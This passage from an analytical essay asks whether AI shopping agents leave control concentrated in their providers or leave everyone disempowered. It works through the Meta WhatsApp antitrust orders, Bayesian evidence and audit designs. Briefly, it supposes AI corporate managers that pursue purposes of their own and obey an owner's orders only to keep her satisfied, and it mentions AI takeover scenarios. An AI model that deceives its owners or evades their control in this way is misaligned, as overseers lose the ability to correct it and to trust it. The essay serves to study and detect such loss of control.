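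Even a company with the latest open model depends on a few others. It needs computing power, which it may rent from a large cloud company. The Autorité wants the European Commission to consider regulating the cloud marketplaces where businesses find models, because their owners can decide which models get noticed. The company also has to reach people through phones and apps that its rivals own, and it needs shops to give its agent access. If the woman ran an open model on her own computer, she could be sure that no provider was changing its instructions, but Amazon could still block her agent.

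### WhatsApp, from the ban to the order

Meta used its ownership of WhatsApp to shut out rival assistants. People could reach ChatGPT and other assistants in the app through an interface that lets businesses connect their systems to it. On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced a policy banning general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity lost access in January 2026, which left Meta's own assistant as the only one.

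The companies behind two smaller assistants, Luzia and Zapia, complained to Brazil's competition authority, CADE, in November, and CADE suspended Meta's new terms in January. Meta appealed, arguing among other things that chatbots could overload the app, but CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the suspension.

But while the suspension was in force, Meta changed its terms again to charge for messages sent by AI chatbots in Brazil. It argued that the order stopped it from excluding chatbots, not from charging them. CADE announced that the tribunal rejected this argument in April 2026 and kept in place a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complied fully. Meta's rivals had obtained a decision but had not regained their previous access.

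The same thing happened in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and issued formal objections in February, and Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee on March 4. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* puts the fee at between 4.9 and 13.2 euro cents a message, depending on the country. At 20 messages a day, a rival would owe Meta between €29 and €79 a month for each user. The head of the company behind Poke, a small assistant, said the price shut rivals out as effectively as the ban had.

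In April the Commission reached the same preliminary view and extended the case to Italy, whose own regulator had acted earlier, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta then offered a month of free access in May. On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, and Ribera said it would expire by June 2029 at the latest.

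Meta obeyed the order, and two days after it was issued, Poke said it would be available again on WhatsApp in Europe (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*). ChatGPT returned on July 13, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*, and OpenAI's help page *1-800-ChatGPT* confirms that it is available there again. It returned only in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

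Meta's managers opposed the order, and the company called it "regulatory overreach" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta appealed in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. In October the Commission published its full decision, in which it rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the reasoning.

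Meta may have complied in Europe, after trying to get round the order in Brazil, partly because the potential penalty was larger. The Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys, which would be about $22 million a day on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion. Brazil's fine was about $50,000 a day at five reais to the dollar. The orders were also worded differently. The European order came after the dispute about fees and required free access, so Meta could no longer argue that a fee was allowed.

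Even the successful order was slow. ChatGPT was missing from WhatsApp for almost six months, and the Commission took nearly eight months to stop the ban after it was announced. Muse, by comparison, took less than three months from launch to reach half of the agent orders on Forter's network. The Commission seldom moves even this fast. It had imposed interim measures only once before under the current law, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

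The order could still end if Meta wins its appeal or the Commission concludes that the company did nothing wrong. The investigation has no legal deadline. An inquiry alone changes nothing for users, who got ChatGPT back because the Commission issued a binding order during the inquiry.

### What success and failure show

Meta's managers removed rival assistants from WhatsApp, and the assistants returned when European officials overruled the managers. People made both decisions, and one of the world's largest companies had to change course, which is good evidence against general human disempowerment in 2026. It is also evidence that Meta's managers don't have final authority, at least in Europe. The officials' institution prevailed over determined opposition, which is more than the unanimity test requires.

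The WhatsApp order concerned access to an app, which a company can switch on or off. An order about what agents choose would be harder to carry out. Suppose the Commission told a provider to make its agent treat identical washing machines equally, wherever a shop displays them. The provider could accept the order, retrain the model and still find that the agent favours the top row. Meta's compliance is therefore weak evidence that a government could correct a bias that the provider doesn't know how to remove.

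A failed order would also be weaker evidence than a successful one. Imagine that orders succeed 60% of the time when a powerful company resists them, but only 5% of the time when nobody controls the agents. After one success, someone who initially thought the two situations equally likely should be about 92% confident that the company is in control. After one failure, they should be only about 70% confident that nobody is, because a powerful company would also defeat 40% of orders.

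Investigators have to find the cause of a failure to learn more from it. In Brazil, the cause was fairly clearly Meta pursuing its own interests. Meta wrote the new terms and defended them before the tribunal, and it showed in Europe that it could suspend its fee for a month when it wanted to. The case therefore supports concentration of control.

The washing machine order would need more work. Investigators could ask what the managers told their engineers to do, and compare the agent's purchases before and after. If the managers had done little, the failure would look like Brazil's. If the managers had made a serious effort, outside engineers with full access to the model could try next. If the outsiders succeeded, it would mean that the provider had lacked skill or persistence. If they failed too, no one could control the bias for the time being, but the government could still order the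 provider to withdraw the agent.

People can withdraw an agent only if they can manage without it. In 2026 they easily can, because agents place well under 1% of online orders. If most households and shops came to rely on one provider's agents, officials might hesitate to switch them off, and the provider could use that reluctance in negotiations. A government that depends less on its citizens, as Kulveit expects, might also be less willing to act on their complaints. Officials would then never order the agents switched off. Investigators would have to find out whether the officials had made a deal with the company, feared the disruption, or followed advice from AI systems they no longer knew how to question.

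## Observations that would tell the outcomes apart

Investigating failed orders one at a time would be slow and could start only after officials had noticed a problem. For earlier warning, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. They would also compare the wealth of industries that rely heavily on AI with that of industries that rely on people. In politics, they suggest tracking how complex laws become and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes.

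These statistics could show that something important was changing, but most would not tell us whether a few people were gaining control or everyone was losing it.

### Why the usual measures rise either way

A rise in the share of online spending that no person approves, even from almost nothing to 40%, probably wouldn't tell the outcomes apart. If Meta's managers decided what Muse bought, they would welcome the rise, because an approval screen gives shoppers a chance to change their minds. Unapproved spending would probably also be high if nobody could direct the agents, and it might be high if agents served people so well that they stopped checking. Someone who never looks at an approval screen may still have control over purchases, such as being able to get a different washing machine by asking for one.

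AI's share of GDP has the same weakness, because economists could record the same share in both Davidson's scenario and Kulveit's. AI does nearly all the work in both, but in Davidson's, human owners direct it and keep the income, while in Kulveit's, the owners have lost their say. Counting the decisions AI makes has a further problem, because an executive can delegate a decision without losing control of the result.

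Measures of concentration don't distinguish the two outcomes. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) combines figures on AI investment, companies' use of AI, robots and energy demand with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration, but it does not estimate AI's causal effects. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a forum post, distinguishes power concentration, in which a few actors hold most of the power, from a power shift, in which many actors hold it but none of them is human. The few actors in the first case could also be AI systems. After an AI takeover, an index of concentration could therefore be high or low, depending on whether a handful of AI systems or millions of them held power.

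*Who's in Charge?* (2026) also looked for disempowerment in individual conversations, and found AI assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users then appeared to follow word for word. The potential for disempowerment became more common over time in the feedback users sent, for reasons that remain unclear. A person who follows such a script has let the assistant make a decision, but the conversation can't show whether the company that made the assistant could have steered what the script said.

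The political measure, whether democratic procedures still work, is more promising because researchers would have to check whether a different vote led to a different result. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence.

### How much an observation should count

To compare two explanations, we can multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities of what we observe under each. Suppose the odds between concentration and disempowerment start at 1 to 1. If heavy unsupervised spending has a probability of 0.9 under each, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 even if the growth in spending looks dramatic.

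An observation might have a probability of 0.6 if control is concentrating and 0.2 if everyone is losing it. The ratio is 3, so making the observation would move even odds to 3 to 1, a 75% chance of concentration. Looking for it and not finding it would move even odds to 1 to 2, because the probabilities of not finding it are 0.4 and 0.8.

A second observation with the same probabilities would raise the odds from 3:1 to 9:1, but only if it were independent of the first under each explanation. AI's share of GDP, its share of corporate decisions and its unsupervised spending all grow when companies use more AI, so tracking all three provides less evidence than three independent measures would.

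The usual measures provide some evidence against users keeping control. Suppose all three outcomes start out equally likely, and heavy unsupervised spending has a probability of only 0.3 if users are in control. Observing it would lower the probability of user control from 33% to 14% and raise concentration and disempowerment to 43% each.

These probabilities are invented, and Davidson and Kulveit would probably choose different ones. It would help if both wrote theirs down before anyone collected the data, because people can explain almost any result afterwards.

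### Better observations

Observations are more useful when the two explanations predict different things:

| What to observe | If control is concentrating in providers | If everyone is losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains when agents depart from users' wishes | Mostly the provider and companies that pay it | No consistent group of people |
| Whether providers can predict and aim a change in purchases | Yes | They can cause changes but not choose the direction |
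| Whether agents from rival providers drift the same way | Only if the providers' interests coincide or they collude | Often, even against the providers' interests |
| Whether companies carry out leaders' costly orders | Yes, and the results last | The orders change little, or the changes don't last |
| Whether legal orders change behaviour | Yes, unless the provider resists | Not even when the provider tries to comply |

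Of these observations, who gains is the easiest to study from outside but the weakest evidence, because people can benefit from things they did not control. For example, if shoppers' AI agents overspend by $20 a purchase and the money goes to shops that pay Meta higher fees, that suggests Meta is steering the agents, but an accident of training could produce the same pattern.

A provider's ability to cause changes is something researchers can measure. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a company's power over the people who use its system as the largest average change that any of its available actions would cause:

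P = max over *f* of (1/*N*) × Σ E[*d*(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))]

*N* is the number of users, *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, and *z*_*f*(*u*) is what she would do if the company took action *f*. The distance *d* measures how much these two behaviors differ, and E is the expected value. For shopping, we can set *d* to 1 if the purchases differ and 0 if they don't, so P is the largest share of purchases that the company could change with one action.

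Suppose listing partner shops first would change 15% of purchases, and telling the agent to persuade people would change 40%. The company's power is then at least 40%, and could be higher because nobody has tested every possible action. Researchers can estimate the effect of an action without knowing the company's aims or how its market works. *Performative Prediction* (2023) says they can use the measure to find out whether a platform could cause a particular change, or what effect its past conduct had.

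The measure reflects the size of a change but not whether anyone intended its direction. A company that replaced its model and accidentally altered 65% of purchases would score higher than one that deliberately redirected 40%. To test for control, managers could give an auditor sealed forecasts of whether each change would raise or lower a brand's share. If 15 of 20 forecasts were correct, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since guessing does that well only about 2% of the time. The auditor could set a harder test by picking a brand at random and having the managers increase its sales, as the researchers did with random e-books.

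Similar behaviour by rival agents is harder to interpret. Parikh found that models' favourites changed when the models gave advice, and this happened at each of the 12 developers with at least three models in the test, in 55% to 74% of categories. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) gives reasons to expect such similarity: overlapping training data, similar model designs and related alignment methods. Rival agents would therefore often agree even if each provider could redirect its own agent. It would be more informative if their choices in response to the same requests moved together over several years towards sellers that paid none of the providers.

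Researchers can also distinguish a preference that models share from one that favours a particular developer. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed Laurito's experiments, in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by the same five models. If models favoured their own writing, each would choose its own descriptions more often than their appeal to the other models would predict. With products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, a gap that chance could easily explain. Across products, scientific abstracts and film summaries, the preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

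The combined data had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium if one existed, so a large premium is unlikely for these models, although they are now old. This weakens the earlier suggestion that sellers may have to write with the same model that buyers' agents use. A preference for AI-written text shared across models could still shift a lot of money between sellers, but it would not naturally favor any single developer.

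Obedience to a leader's order is evidence that the leader is in control only if the order costs the company money, because an AI system that pursued only profit would carry out a profitable order anyway. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence because the company gave up sales, at least for a while. Researchers should also check a year later whether the company is still obeying the order or has found another way to do what the leader prohibited.

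A legal order tests disempowerment better when the company tries to comply, because its managers and the government then want the same thing. The WhatsApp order was about access, and there has been no comparable test of whether a government and a willing provider can together change what agents choose.

### An audit of 1,000 purchases

An auditor could apply several of these ideas to a single agent. The figures in this example are invented. The auditor collects 1,000 shopping requests, sets up copies of online shops with fixed prices and stock, and records what the agent buys. She then runs the requests again with nothing changed, and 5% of the purchases differ because language models are partly random.

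Next, she runs the requests three more times, changing one thing each time. First, she reverses the user's preference, so that a woman who would pay more for a quiet washing machine now accepts noise to save money. Then she restores that preference and reverses one of the provider's settings, so that an agent that favoured partner shops now favours other shops. Finally, she restores the setting and replaces the model with a newer version. The table shows, for three imaginary cases, the share of purchases that differ from the original ones.

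| What the auditor changes | Users in control | Provider in control | Nobody in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The user's preference | 75% | 25% | 15% |
| The provider's setting | 10% | 70% | 12% |
| The model version | 12% | 15% | 65% |

The auditor subtracts 5 percentage points from each result because about 5% of purchases would have changed anyway. When users are in control, reversing their preferences then accounts for 70 points, compared with 5 for the provider's setting and 7 for the new model. When the provider is in control, its setting accounts for 65 points, users' preferences for 20 and the new model for 10. The provider has most of the control in that case, but users still have some.

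When nobody is in control, the new model accounts for 60 points, users' preferences for 10 and the provider's setting for 7. The provider's managers chose to install the new model but could not predict which products would gain, so they did not control how the update changed purchases. If their sealed forecasts had been accurate, the same 60 points would have been evidence that the provider was in control.

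The results don't have to add up to 100%, because one purchase can depend on both the user and the provider. Small differences between the results could be due to chance. With 1,000 purchases, the margin of error on a 5-point effect is a little over 2 points, so the auditor can't tell whether the provider's setting or the new model matters more when users are in control.

She must also check that purchases changed in the right direction. If the woman now wants a cheap machine and the agent switches from one expensive machine to another, the purchase has changed, but the woman has not gained control over it.

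"Nobody in control" here means that neither users nor the provider is in control. A retailer might be, so the auditor would have to repeat the test with the retailer's badges and the order of its listings. She should also try several of the provider's settings, because if she reversed only one that hardly mattered, she could wrongly conclude that the provider had no control.

Parts of this audit have already been done. Allouah and colleagues repeated their August 2025 tests in late September and found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, though Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row more strongly. They also tested the agents with instructions to ignore position and a statement that the user was sensitive to price. With these instructions, a 10% price cut raised the odds that Claude would choose a product by 81%, up from about 20%. The retailer's "Overall Pick" badge, which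 had strongly attracted Claude and GPT-4.1, had almost no effect on them. Users who state a clear preference can therefore take some control back from a retailer.

Allouah and colleagues also studied a version of the model replacement, when Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and a different brand's office lamp became the best seller. They did not have Google's forecasts, so they couldn't tell whether anyone at Google could have predicted these shifts.

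### What a count of changed purchases can miss

Two influences can change the same number of purchases and still differ greatly in strength. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed AI models pairs of nearly identical headphones or coffee makers, one of which had an added sentence, such as a claim that it was a bestseller. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the versions they tested won at least 95% of choices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $600 washing machine, those increases would be about $10 and $128.

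An auditor could use the same method to estimate how much extra a user might pay because of a provider's setting, and so how much the provider could charge sellers for using it.

Buecheler and colleagues also warn that a preference for the first option can look like indifference. Suppose an agent always buys whichever of two machines is listed first. If the auditor swaps their positions half the time, the agent will buy each machine 50% of the time, as it would if it were choosing at random. The auditor has to look at the results for each ordering separately to see that position decided every purchase. In the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, position decided the choice for 40% of items in the median run.

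An auditor comparing providers should add more models before adding more purchase trials. Żatuchin calculates that testing five models with 3,000 trials per pairing would have an 85% chance of detecting a five-point preference for a model's own writing. Testing eight models with 200 trials per pairing would do slightly better. Extra trials reduce the randomness in each pairing's result, but not the differences between pairings.

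Replaying recorded conversations can also hide steering, because a provider can influence a purchase through the questions its agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. When an assistant asked a neutral question, a separate AI system that knew nothing about sponsorship recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases. When the assistant had instructions to ask about the sponsored product's main advantage and avoid its rival's, the figure rose to 70%. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's interest but told the assistant to remain helpful, had no effect.

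If the auditor reversed the sponsorship but reused the old questions and answers, she would find no effect, because the steering had already happened in those conversations. She needs to rerun each conversation from the beginning.

### Four hard cases

One hard case is an accidental bias, such as an agent's preference for the first machine in a list, that managers discover and keep for the fees it brings. Audits before and after the discovery would give the same figures, even though the managers gained control in between. The auditor can detect that control only by testing a setting the provider doesn't use, such as randomly ordered lists. If shuffling the lists changed 45% of purchases, the managers would have a way to redirect them. The auditor would then need the company's records to learn when the managers found out about the bias.

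A model's preference for its maker's assistant could similarly become a decision. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* suggests that the preference comes from the model's recognition of itself. Anthropic could test this by telling a Claude model that another company had made it, then asking it to recommend an assistant. If it named Claude about as often as other companies' models do, Anthropic would know what caused the bias, and leaving it in place would then be a choice, even if nobody had originally intended it.

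A profitable company whose AI managers make all its decisions is hard to classify for a different reason. Its human owners receive the profits, as they would in the corporations that Arbel and colleagues propose, so a study of who gains would suggest that control is concentrated in the owners. But the managers might seek profits for purposes of their own. As long as managers and owners both want the company to make money, its accounts can't show whose wishes it follows.

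An owner could test her control by ordering the company to stop selling its most profitable washing machine because it breaks after four years. Suppose the probability that the company obeys is 0.8 if she is in control and 0.2 if she isn't. If she started with even odds that she was in control, obedience would raise them to 4 to 1. AI managers might obey one order just to keep her satisfied, so she would need to give several, including some the managers had advised against, and have someone the managers did not choose check the results.

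If the managers ignored the owner, she would have lost control of the company's decisions, but she might still be able to close it. Many such companies would be hard to sum up in one figure. The measure of human agency that Sienicki and Sienicki use, which runs from 0 to 1, doesn't show how influence is spread among people. A score near the middle could mean that every owner had some control over their company, or that a few owners had all the control.

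Competition can force providers to behave alike even when each controls its own agent. Suppose five providers' agents all push quick purchases. In an audit, reversing one provider's setting changes 70% of its agents' purchases, which suggests that its managers are in control. But when the managers reverse the setting in the real market, revenue falls and they restore it within months. The audit measures whether managers can change their agents' behavior, but not whether they can sustain the change against competitors.

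In Hardt and colleagues' model of two companies that offer perfect substitutes, competition can reduce each company's power to zero. But if companies that share a market collude, their power adds up to that of a monopoly. An auditor should therefore ask what would happen if all five providers changed the setting together. If purchases changed and stayed changed, the five would have control as a group, even though none had it alone. A law that applied to all of them at once would be a natural test. If all five sincerely tried to make the change and purchases drifted back, that would be much better evidence of disempowerment than the same result from one provider.

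Low power for each provider can also be a good sign. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, companies lose power because users can leave for a better offer. The auditor would have to reverse users' preferences to find out whether users had gained control or nobody had it.

The last case is a provider that steers people for their own good. Suppose the provider's agent refuses to buy washing machines that have caused fires, even when a user asks for the cheapest one. In the audit, reversing the provider's safety setting would change far more purchases than reversing users' preferences, so the provider is in control, and it is using that control well. Judging by who gains would wrongly suggest that users are in control, because they benefit and the provider may lose a fee.

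Whether this matters depends on what the user can still decide. If the woman can read the warning and turn off the safety setting, she keeps control at what Chin and colleagues call a higher level. Otherwise, she depends on the provider's managers continuing to have good intentions.

It can also be impossible to tell from outside whether steering helped someone. In Li's example, two pairs of headphones have equally good battery life, but one is more comfortable and the other is better on a feature the assistant never asks about. Two shoppers both truthfully say that comfort matters more to them than battery life, and the assistant recommends the comfortable pair to both. For a shopper who cares most about comfort, the comfortable pair scores 0.80 and the other 0.53. For a shopper who cares most about the other feature, the comfortable pair scores 0.53 and the other 0.76. The conversations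 and purchases are identical, so an auditor who has only those can't tell which shopper the assistant served well.

### What outsiders can't see

People outside a provider can already do part of the audit. They can create test accounts, send the same requests many times, and change the user's stated preference. Researchers have long studied search engines this way, using accounts with no history and changing one thing at a time. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Hannák and colleagues, which found that about 11.7% of Google's results differed between otherwise identical users. It also reports that a model named a local supplier in every run when the question was in the local language, while global suppliers dominated its answers in English. An auditor who changed both the language and the preference would therefore not know which one had changed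 the purchase.

Test accounts may not show how an agent treats real users. An agent that has stored years of someone's purchases may treat her differently from a new account, and a provider may recognise an auditor's unusual pattern of requests. Researchers could instead recruit real users who agree to share their histories. They would also have to ask those users what they wanted before the agent began its questions, because the conversation alone can't show it.

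Reversing a provider's setting requires the provider's help, or a legal power to demand it. Outsiders usually can't see the agent's full standing instructions, how it ranks products, or what each shop pays. An auditor could change these settings in a separate copy of the system without affecting real purchases. She would also need a list of the settings that managers considered but didn't use, since a bias they decided to keep may depend on one of those.

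Researchers can also lose access to old model versions. Google withdrew the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash while Allouah and colleagues were studying it, and they could compare it with its replacement only because they had already tested it. If providers kept working copies of retired versions for auditors, researchers could investigate a sudden shift in sales after it happened. Allouah and colleagues want developers or independent evaluators to publish profiles of how each agent responds to price, ratings, badges and position, and they want important updates disclosed. Such profiles would make changes easier to notice, but auditors would also need dated forecasts from before an update to find out whether the provider had intended a change.

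Retailers have data that neither users nor providers have. Their records show which products an agent viewed and which it bought, and they can change a page's layout for the test. To follow an agent that leaves one shop and buys at another, an auditor would need records from several retailers and would need to know which shops had blocked the agent.

Evidence about leaders' orders is the hardest to get. An auditor would need to know what an executive asked for, what it was likely to cost, who or what carried it out, and whether it was still in force a year later. Companies have good reasons to keep such records private, including trade secrets and lawsuits. A regulator could examine them in confidence and publish only how many costly orders the company carried out, but the company would still have to record the orders that failed. If AI systems wrote those records, the regulator would also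 need to check a sample against purchases, payments and interviews with staff.
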